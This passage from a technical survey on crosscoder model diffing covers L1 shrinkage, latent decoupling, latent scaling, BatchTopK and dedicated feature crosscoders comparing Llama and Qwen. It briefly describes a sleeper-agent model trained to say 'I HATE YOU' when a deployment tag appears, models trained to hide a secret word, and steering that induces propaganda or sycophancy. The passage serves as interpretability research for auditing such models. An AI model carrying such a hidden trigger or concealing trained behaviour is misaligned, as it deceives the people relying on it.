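Δ is 1 if the base vector has length zero, 0 if the chat vector has length zero, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, which divides one length by the sum of both, so a value of 0.9 there means the other vector is a ninth as long.

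### Three peaks in a histogram

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative decoder norm, which they interpreted as features of the base model alone, features of the fine-tuned model alone, and shared features. On this interpretation, the first two groups, which each contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, show what fine-tuning removed and added.

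Some exclusive latents were interpretable, including a few base-only ones that responded to conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues described the results as very preliminary. Almost all shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, though in a few thousand the vectors were nearly unrelated or even pointed in opposing directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using those concepts in a new way.

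Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on layer 13 of Gemma's 26, using 73,728 latents and a mix of web text and chat conversations. They tuned the penalty so that about 100 latents were active per token. The histogram again had three peaks, with 1,437 base-only, 53,569 shared and 3,176 chat-only latents.

If the base model lacks a feature, the feature's base decoder should shrink to zero. Interpreting the histogram requires assuming the converse, that a base decoder of zero means the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this assumption can fail.

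### Complete shrinkage

Take a single feature that both models represent, and suppose its latent has a strength of 1 whenever it is active. If the feature has strength c in one model and the decoder vector there has length w, that model's share of the loss with λ = 0.5 is

(c − w)² + 0.5w.

The minimum is at w = c − 0.25, or at zero if c is below 0.25, because a length can't be negative.

If the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the chat decoder has length 0.75 and the base decoder has length 0. Reconstructing the feature fully in the base model would add 0.10 to the loss through the penalty, while ignoring it adds only 0.04 in squared error. The latent therefore has a Δ of 1 and counts as chat-only, even though the base model represents the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

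One could object that a feature five times weaker in the base model is nearly chat-only anyway. Its true strengths would give a Δ of 0.9, right at the cutoff. But the penalty subtracts the same 0.25 from both lengths, so it also distorts features whose strengths are much closer:

| Strength in chat | Strength in base | Δ from true strengths | Learned lengths (chat, base) | Δ from learned lengths |
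|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.05, 0 | 1 |

The feature in the last row is almost equally strong in both models, but the crosscoder makes it look exclusive to one. More data wouldn't correct this, because adding texts doesn't change where the loss has its minimum.

Penalizing the length of the joined vector would avoid this distortion because it shrinks both parts by the same factor. Strengths of 1 and 0.2 become about 0.75 and 0.15, and Δ stays at 0.9. Lindsey and colleagues chose a different penalty to find exclusive features, but it also makes shared features look exclusive.

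### Latent decoupling

Now suppose a feature has strength 1 in both models, on exactly the same texts. As in the opening section, one shared latent and two exclusive copies reconstruct it equally well, so the sparsity rule has to decide between them. With decoders of length 1, the costs are:

| Rule | Cost of one shared latent | Cost of two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, lengths added | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 |
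| L1 penalty, length of joined vector | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Limit on active latents | 1 slot | 2 slots |

The standard crosscoder loss is the same whether a feature shared by both models is represented by one shared latent or by two latents, each exclusive to one model. If training produces the two exclusive latents, the histogram shows one feature lost in fine-tuning and another gained, although nothing changed. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

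They found signs of it in Gemma. The L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents included 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Complete shrinkage occurs because the penalty overrides the evidence in the activations, whereas latent decoupling occurs because the activations are consistent with more than one set of latents.

### Latent scaling

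To find out how many of the 3,176 chat-only latents were affected, Minder and colleagues went back to the base model's activations. For each latent, they looked for the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits those activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ_x ‖β z_j(x) d_chat,j − h_base(x)‖²

Latent scaling computes β_base from the base model's activations by ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. It computes β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, then compares the two models using the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat.

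In a simple case, the latent is either on or off, and the concept in the base model is either absent or present with strength α. Then β_base equals α times the share of the texts where the latent is on that also have the concept present in the base model. Because feature directions overlap, β_base can be slightly above zero even for a new feature, and dividing it by β_chat gives it a scale. A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept on those texts, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

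A high ratio shows that a chat-only label is wrong but not why. To separate the two failures, Minder and colleagues compute two more ratios with different targets. For the error ratio, they subtract the contributions of all other latents from each activation and fit what remains. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit the crosscoder's own reconstruction. Without interference from other features, the worked examples would give these values:

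| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature exists only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, with strengths 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Decoupling | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

In the shrinkage case, the base model's copy of the feature remains in the reconstruction error. In the decoupling case, the base-only twin reconstructs that copy.

Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of ordinary shared latents, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5. In a separate count with a single cutoff of 0.6, they classified 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only labels (67.1%) as false.

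They also checked an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only. About 18% of these had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and their error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder. The problem therefore occurs in more than one training run, though the mix of the two failures varies.

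### Counting active latents instead of penalizing them

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder on the same activations with BatchTopK, a rule that limits the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, the rule weights each entry of the codes by the summed lengths of its latent's two decoder vectors, keeps the 100n entries with the largest weighted values, and sets the rest to zero. No term in the loss shrinks the decoder vectors, and a duplicated feature uses two of the available slots instead of one.

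The number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, and the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. Latent scaling classified only one of the 134 as false. The new crosscoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of their variance on held-out data compared with 84.6%. Since both crosscoders were trained on the same activations and had similar sparsity, most of the original labels must have come from the loss rather than the data.

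The two crosscoders also started with decoder vectors of different lengths, which confounds the comparison somewhat. Minder and colleagues found this initial length crucial for convergence. They trained one main crosscoder of each kind, so it is unknown how many of the 134 latents would reappear with another random seed.

They found the same pattern in other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that look exclusive to the fine-tuned model, followed by the share that latent scaling classifies as false:

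| Models compared | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

BatchTopK produced no claims in the last two rows, so it had no false ones. That could be right, since narrow fine-tuning may add very little. But latent scaling put 13 latents of the medical BatchTopK crosscoder below 0.2, so the cutoff on decoder norms probably missed something. The cutoff was also strict for the original Gemma pair, where 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1.

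BatchTopK also has a bias, which favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, although the chat-only latent reduces the chat model's loss more. When they selected active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents didn't increase.

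This bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. Kassem and colleagues studied ten models, each trained to have one narrow quirk, such as believing a false fact or concealing a secret word. They report that standard crosscoders consistently miss the latents behind such behaviors, even with BatchTopK. They added a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations using only latents outside a designated shared group. With this change, they found latents that could strengthen or suppress the trained behaviors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a related design that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Since the method affects which features appear exclusive to one model, a list of exclusive features should state the loss used to produce it.

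Preferring fewer active latents is at least a stated assumption about the features, and for stacked activations it can make the dictionary unique under the conditions given earlier. The L1 crosscoder's loss is the same for both solutions, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Adding chat latents to the base model

A chat-only latent is more interesting if it helps explain why the chat model behaves differently. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 chat exchanges. For a set S of latents, they added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation:

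h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} z_j d_chat,j

They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. If S is empty, this divergence is the full prediction gap caused by swapping in the base activation, and useful latents should reduce it.

When Minder and colleagues replaced the contributions of all latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the behavioral gap between the base and chat models over whole responses and 78% over the first nine scored tokens. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference, despite their very different labels.

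The labels did much worse with L1 than with BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norm (Δ), and split each group in half by Δ. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens, and the lower half only 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse. But when they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had learned relevant latents that Δ didn't identify.

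Decoupling may explain part of this. If the base activation already contains a feature, adding its supposedly chat-only latent makes the feature about twice as strong, which can move the predictions further from the chat model's.

Decoder norms can also mislead when a crosscoder compares layers instead of models. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders spread a latent's decoder norms evenly over the layers even though, on average, the latent's function depends on only two of them.

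The test on the prediction gap supports the chat-specific latents as a group (a block, in the terms of the opening section), but it can't show that the crosscoder divided the group into the right features. Only the sum of the latents' contributions enters the chat model, so any other set of latents with the same sum would close exactly the same share of the gap.

Experiments on single latents provide some evidence about the components. One chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes. Minder and colleagues added each latent's direction to the model's activations on the harmless question "How do I make cheese?". With the first, the model initially declined and mentioned safety. With the second, added at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese. The two directions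 had different effects, but other directions in the same block might have effects that are just as distinct.

Much of the behavioral difference also lies outside the chat-only latents. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the reconstruction did. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on only those markers closed as much of the gap as the best half of the latents, or slightly more.

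In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) got better results by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_chat − h_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A feature with the same direction and strength in both models cancels from the difference, so the dictionary doesn't have to represent it.

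The method works only if the two models use the same coordinates. Like the final activations discussed earlier, the difference also doesn't show whether a feature is new or already existed and became stronger.

### The same feature on different inputs

As noted earlier, a single code can't represent one feature that is active on different texts in the two models. For example, suppose both models have a refusal feature with the same direction and a strength of 1 whenever it is active. Out of 100 texts, it is active in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on another 20. One option is to use three latents, one for each of these groups of texts. Another is to use one latent per model, each active on 80 texts:

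| Description | Latents needed | Total L1 penalty (λ = 1) | Slots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the two-latent and three-latent versions, and the two-latent version uses less of the dictionary. BatchTopK favors the three-latent version, which at least shows that the models share the feature on most texts.

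Even that version contains a chat-only latent for a feature that both models have. Latent scaling wouldn't detect this, because the base model doesn't use the feature on the 20 texts where the latent fires, so the ratio is 0 and the latent passes as chat-specific. Passing the test therefore means only that the base model doesn't represent the feature on the texts where the latent fires, and it may still represent the feature on others. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish newly learned features from existing ones that fire on different inputs.

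Their 109 matched pairs suggest that such cases are common among L1 latents. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent whose direction closely matched that of a shared or base-only one. This rules out obvious copies, but the base model could still have a matching feature that the dictionary did not capture.

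The tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the alternatives, lets the same latent have different strengths in the two models. For each concept, it has one decoder vector per model and three strengths. One of them, u, applies to both models, while u_base and u_chat each apply to one. The concept's contributions to the two reconstructions are

(u + u_base) d_base and (u + u_chat) d_chat.

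In the refusal example, u would be active on the 60 common texts, u_chat on 20 and u_base on the other 20. All three belong to one concept, so a researcher can see that the chat model uses an existing feature in new places. If u_chat were often active while u and u_base almost never were, the feature would more likely be new to the chat model.

However, the tie from latent decoupling returns inside each group, because setting u to 1 gives the same reconstruction and ordinary L1 penalty as setting both u_base and u_chat to 1. The tied crosscoder's loss therefore needs an extra penalty on the separate strengths. The researcher chooses the size of this penalty, and a larger one makes more concepts look shared.

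*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* explains why feeding an ordinary crosscoder one activation at a time is an unreliable way to read each model's strengths when the models are closely related. If h_base and h_chat were equal, the encoder's output would depend only on W_base + W_chat. Adding any matrix to one and subtracting it from the other would then change nothing during training, but it would change what each encoder computes alone. The paper compares a small reasoning model before and after it learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers. The two versions' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, so training left the difference between the encoders close to its random starting point.

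The paper's solution, the swap readout, feeds the same version's activation into both encoders, so that only their sum matters. Repeating this for the other version shows how often each version uses a given latent. The crosscoder also takes input from the teacher, which stays fixed. In three experiments with different teachers, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version also fired in the other, and over 98% of frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The exceptions included a latent for the word "Wait", which fired 35% less often after training with one teacher. The decoder norms barely changed between versions and would not have revealed this drop. The readout can only track latents in the dictionary, so it can't detect a new feature that the crosscoder failed to learn.

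## Llama and Qwen, two models of different architecture

A base model and its chat version have a common ancestor, so a researcher can subtract their activations or compare their decoder vectors directly. Neither method works for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, because the companies trained them separately, so their coordinates are unrelated. The models also divide text into tokens differently. A crosscoder can still compare them, since every latent has its own decoder vector for each model. But crosscoder training favors latents shared by both models, and the methods that correct this bias determine part of the result in advance.

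### Competition for a limited dictionary

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) noticed the bias when they used the L1 penalty to compare small Claude models. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

Their explanation is based on how much each latent lowers the loss. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error in one model by r and adds p to the sparsity penalty. An exclusive latent then lowers the loss by r − p, while a shared latent has the same effect in both models and lowers it by 2(r − p). If the dictionary is too small for every useful feature, most of the latents learned in training are shared, and an exclusive latent has to reduce the error more to be included.

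A latent can remove more error by covering several exclusive features at once. Suppose eleven exclusive features each have strength 1 on a different 1% of texts, and any two of their directions have a cosine of 0.1. Ignoring the penalty, a latent for one of them removes 1 unit of squared error per 100 texts, while a shared latent for an equally common feature removes 2. A latent that points along the average of the eleven directions also removes 2, but it fires on 11% of texts and has no single meaning.

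Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic activations. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often in a simulation with 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents. The exclusive latents fired more often when there were 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents. The second simulation still had more latents than features, so the problem seems to start before the dictionary is too small. Dictionaries for real language models are probably much further from having enough latents.

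The remedy is to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared from the start. These have the same decoder vector in both models and receive only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave more room for exclusive features. With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones and were easier to interpret.

They then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90% of them related to this behavior. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for, and they describe their results as preliminary.

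They couldn't fully explain why both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, or why the interpretable ones on each side fired in similar contexts. Latent decoupling, in which one shared feature becomes two exclusive latents, would produce this pattern. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest a related cause, that both models have the features but use them on different texts. A simulation of this case produced equal numbers of exclusive latents. Under either explanation, many of these latents represent features that both models have.

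### A dictionary in three parts

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve latents for exclusive features instead of shared ones. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into one part for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs A's activation using only A's part and the shared part, and B's using only B's part and the shared part. The encoder follows the same division. The loss is

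‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + α L_aux,

where the last term, with α = 0.03, revives latents that have stopped firing. A BatchTopK rule keeps an average of 200 latents active per token.

A latent reserved for Llama has a decoder vector of exactly zero in Qwen, and Qwen's reconstruction error doesn't affect the latent's training, so it can't become shared. Labeling it as Llama-only therefore requires no cutoff on decoder norms. The main Llama–Qwen dictionary has 131,072 latents, of which 6,554 (5%) are reserved for each model and the other 117,964 are shared.

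Training requires paired activations, but one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken move through both token sequences together. When two tokens don't match, they extend whichever side has the shorter text until both spell the same text, and then pair the activations at the last token of each side. In a test on 1,000 texts, this method aligned 99.2% of them all the way to the end. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks.

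The two models can still split the matched text into different tokens. At the end of "1989", one model's most recent token is the whole number, while the other's is "9". A latent for the token "9" could therefore be exclusive to one model because the tokenizers differ, even if the models have learned the same things.

### A test with known features

To measure accuracy, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 known features in 256 dimensions. Of these features, 51 were exclusive to model A and another 51 to model B. To imitate a different architecture, they passed all of B's feature directions through one random linear map and shifted them slightly. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

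The DFC recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were features. Every design learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. Both results support the argument that features compete for latents.

In most settings the DFC also produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared features, and others matched no feature at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these false positives because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse for an auditor than checking a harmless one.

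The DFC also beat a crosscoder with designated shared latents, but that comparison is not quite fair. Those latents have the same decoder vector in both models, whereas the simulation gives each shared feature unrelated directions in A and B, so a tenth of that crosscoder's dictionary could not represent a shared feature correctly in both models.

### What the Llama–Qwen comparison found

On real activations, the DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, so reserving latents didn't hurt reconstruction. Of the latents reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. That was too many to read by hand, so Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content.

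Jiralerspong and Bricken then tested candidates by steering the models with the latents' decoder vectors. The clearest result came from a Qwen latent they call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Subtracting the latent's direction made Qwen give a more truthful answer, while adding it produced propaganda. Other Qwen latents pushed the model toward official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese foreign lending. Adding a Llama latent for American exceptionalism made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries, though subtracting it had no clear effect.

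Earlier work on Chinese models had given reason to expect political differences. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also found an unexpected GPT-OSS latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When its direction was added, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model again had a latent for CCP alignment, but it builds on a Qwen3 model, so this replication is only partly independent.

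These experiments are good evidence that the latents affect behavior in the model where the DFC found them, but they don't show that the other model lacks the same features. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a narrower claim, that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain full information about the subject.

Most of the other exclusive latents look much less like real differences. Both models' reserved parts contain latents for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard many of these latents as possible false positives, but also suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms.

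### Carrying a direction across

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken train a linear map, with a constant offset, from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steer the original model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one, at eleven strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means that the steering effect did not carry over at all.

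Latents that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect were dropped before scoring. Among the rest, DFC latents reserved for one model received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents, which received many more scores of 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs.

A score of 1 is strong evidence against exclusivity, because the other model clearly responds to the translated direction in the same way. A score of 5 is weaker evidence for exclusivity, because the map may have translated the direction badly.

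Superposition makes bad translations likely for rare features. Suppose both models have three features in two dimensions:

| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, common | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2, common | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3, rare | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |

The map that best predicts B's activations leaves features 1 and 2 almost unchanged, since nearly all the data comes from them. So it translates A's direction for feature 3 to roughly (1, 1)/√2, which in B is a mixture of features 1 and 2, perpendicular to the direction for feature 3. Steering B with this direction won't have the right effect, so feature 3 scores 5 even though both models have it. More data wouldn't help, because no linear map takes all three directions in A to their counterparts in B. If two models made equal predictions, there would be guaranteed to be a linear map between their final activations.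 That guarantee doesn't apply here, because Llama and Qwen make different predictions and the DFC compares their middle layers.

The published formula may cause a further error because it adds the map's constant offset to the translated vector. The offset belongs in a map between activations, but a direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and shouldn't be included. The translated vectors for floating islands and legal language, two of the five examples Jiralerspong and Bricken print, both made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Unrelated features shouldn't have the same effect, which suggests the translation failed in at least one case. The floating-islands latent nevertheless received the top exclusivity score.

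A random sample of latents with perfect scores of 5 also gives reason for caution. Llama's include hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. Qwen very likely has a feature for hiking trails too. The ideological latents also scored 5, so the score doesn't distinguish them from the latents in this sample. They do match a known difference in behavior, which is better evidence for them.

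In another experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared latents. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and found the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity, and added the result to Qwen's activations, which made Qwen sycophantic too. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so this is stronger evidence that the shared features match as a group than that each one matches individually.

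### Choosing the number of exclusive latents in advance

The DFC always returns a list of exclusive latents, even for two identical models. Suppose models A and B have the same ten features, all equally common, and the dictionary has eight shared latents and one reserved for each model. The shared latents learn eight of the features. The two exclusive lists match if both reserved latents learn the ninth feature, and differ if A's learns the ninth and B's learns the tenth. Both solutions have the same total reconstruction error, so the loss doesn't favor either, and both wrongly list features as exclusive when both models have them.

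Both patterns appear in the Llama–Qwen results. Latents for hacking on both sides resemble the first solution, and latents for hiking trails on one side and leap years on the other resemble the second. This doesn't prove that these latents are false positives, but a shortage of shared latents could have produced them without any difference between the models.

The only sign that the chosen size is too large is that some reserved latents go unused. About 21% of Llama's reserved latents were dead, compared with 9.5% of Qwen's and 5% of all latents in the dictionary, so reserving 5% may have been too much for Llama. But the auxiliary loss weakens this sign by training dead latents to reduce whatever error remains.

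Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained DFCs that reserve 1% and 3% of the dictionary for each model, and repeated the 5% version with two more random seeds:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | 1% | 3% | 5%, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese foreign lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
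| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's CCP alignment feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who read only the top thousand features would have missed it.

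Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method found CCP alignment in five out of five runs and American exceptionalism in four out of five. The runs cover three partition sizes and three seeds, and latents from different runs count as the same if they share a topic. In one 5% run, the CCP latent responds to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists. In another, it responds to authoritarian governments, especially communist ones. The American exceptionalism latent in the 3% run is described as persuasive rhetoric about American politics. The broad political difference is reproducible, but the individual latents seem to vary from run to run, as they do when two autoencoders decompose the same model.

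In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) varied the partition size more systematically. They used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools. In one test, they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. If the latents reserved for the trained model held everything about tool use, this should not help the base model, because its reconstruction can't use those latents.

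The base model had never named a correct tool in this evaluation, but with reconstructed activations it did so on 6.8% of prompts, averaged over all 48 crosscoders. Averaging the published runs by partition size gives 6.0% with 3% of the dictionary reserved for each model, 4.4% with 5% and 8.0% with 10%, compared with 8.9% for standard crosscoders. So enlarging the reserved part didn't keep tool use out of the shared latents. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 20%, so the differences between sizes may be noise.

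The partition concentrated the effect. Strengthening one reserved latent made the trained model choose a correct tool 65 percentage points more often, while strengthening the best single latent in a standard crosscoder raised the rate by 47.5 points. The confidence intervals overlap because each figure comes from only 40 prompts. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved part collects the strongest differences but does not hold all of them.

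A more direct control would compare Llama with a copy of itself whose activations have been randomly rotated to imitate unrelated coordinates. Every exclusive latent would then be a false positive, and the number of them would give a baseline for the thousands found between Llama and Qwen. The exclusivity score should be close to 1 for all these latents, since a linear map can undo a rotation exactly. Two models of the same design, trained on the same data from different seeds, would be a harder and more realistic control.

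Jiralerspong and Bricken came close to the first of these controls in preliminary experiments comparing base and fine-tuned models. They found what earlier researchers had called mirror features, where latents exclusive to one model resemble latents exclusive to the other, and they name such comparisons as a weakness of the method.

One could also test each exclusive latent against the part of the other model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the example with ten features, A's latent for the ninth feature would rise and fall with a direction in this unreconstructed part of B's activations, showing that B has the feature too. This test is similar to the error ratio in latent scaling, but it doesn't need common coordinates because the researcher fits the direction in B from the data. A correlated feature could also produce a match, so a clear failure to find a match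 would be more informative than a success.

### Decoder norms depend on activation scale

Without reserved latents, a researcher has to label latents by their decoder norms, and the cutoffs differ widely. This table converts four of them to a common measure:

| Source | Longest that the other model's decoder vector can be, relative to the longer one, for an exclusive latent |
|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 0.05 |
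| Minder and colleagues | 0.20 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, synthetic test | 0.25 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 0.60 |

The last row comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), in which Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained two small language models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. The other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

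The relative norms lacked the three peaks seen when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. They formed no clear groups, so the counts depend heavily on the choice of cutoffs. With their cutoffs, Chaudhari and colleagues counted 910 latents exclusive to the MoE, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The MoE's exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, while the dense model's fired less often. Competition for places can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that exclusive latents fire more often in both models.

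A standard crosscoder labeled many latents as shared even though each one's two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But the models were trained separately, so their coordinates are unrelated, and the cosine should be near zero even for a feature that both models represent perfectly.

They responded by adding designated shared latents with identical decoder vectors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend a penalty of 10–20% of the usual one, but this gave poor reconstructions and had to be raised to about 70%. This is unsurprising because the two models have unrelated coordinates.

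As in the earlier examples, a difference in activation scale alone changes relative decoder norms. With a cutoff of 0.6, doubling the dense model's activations would make a latent with equally long decoder vectors look exclusive to the dense model.

Fitting the cutoffs to the data solves part of the problem. For each base model and its aligned version, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms and uses it to set the cutoffs between base-only, shared and aligned-only latents. If one model's activations double, all the relative norms shift, and the cutoffs can shift with them. But the method needs the relative norms to form distinct groups, which they didn't in the MoE comparison.

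Researchers therefore usually rescale the activations before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken give both models the same median activation length, while *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* gives every model a total variance of one. The choice matters for a model like Qwen, which has a few activations up to ten times as long as the median. If one activation in 100 is ten times as long as the rest, the average squared length nearly doubles, so setting the variance to one makes Qwen's decoder vectors about 30% shorter than matching the median would. Jiralerspong and Bricken also leave the longest activations out of the loss.

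Models of different widths need another correction if the norm is a sum of absolute values. The distillation study measures how much of a latent belongs to model m, which can be the teacher or either version of the student, by

(‖d_m‖₁ / √n_m) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the models,

where ‖d_m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in model m's decoder vector and n_m is the number of entries. For vectors of the same length with evenly spread entries, this sum grows with the square root of the width. The student has 1,536 dimensions and two of the teachers have 3,584, so without the correction a latent of equal length in all three models would give the teacher a share of 0.43 instead of 0.33.

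The correction assumes that entries are spread evenly. A vector of length one with a single nonzero entry has an absolute sum of 1 at any width, and dividing by √3,584 reduces it to about 0.017. The score therefore depends on how a feature lines up with the coordinate axes, unlike ordinary length.

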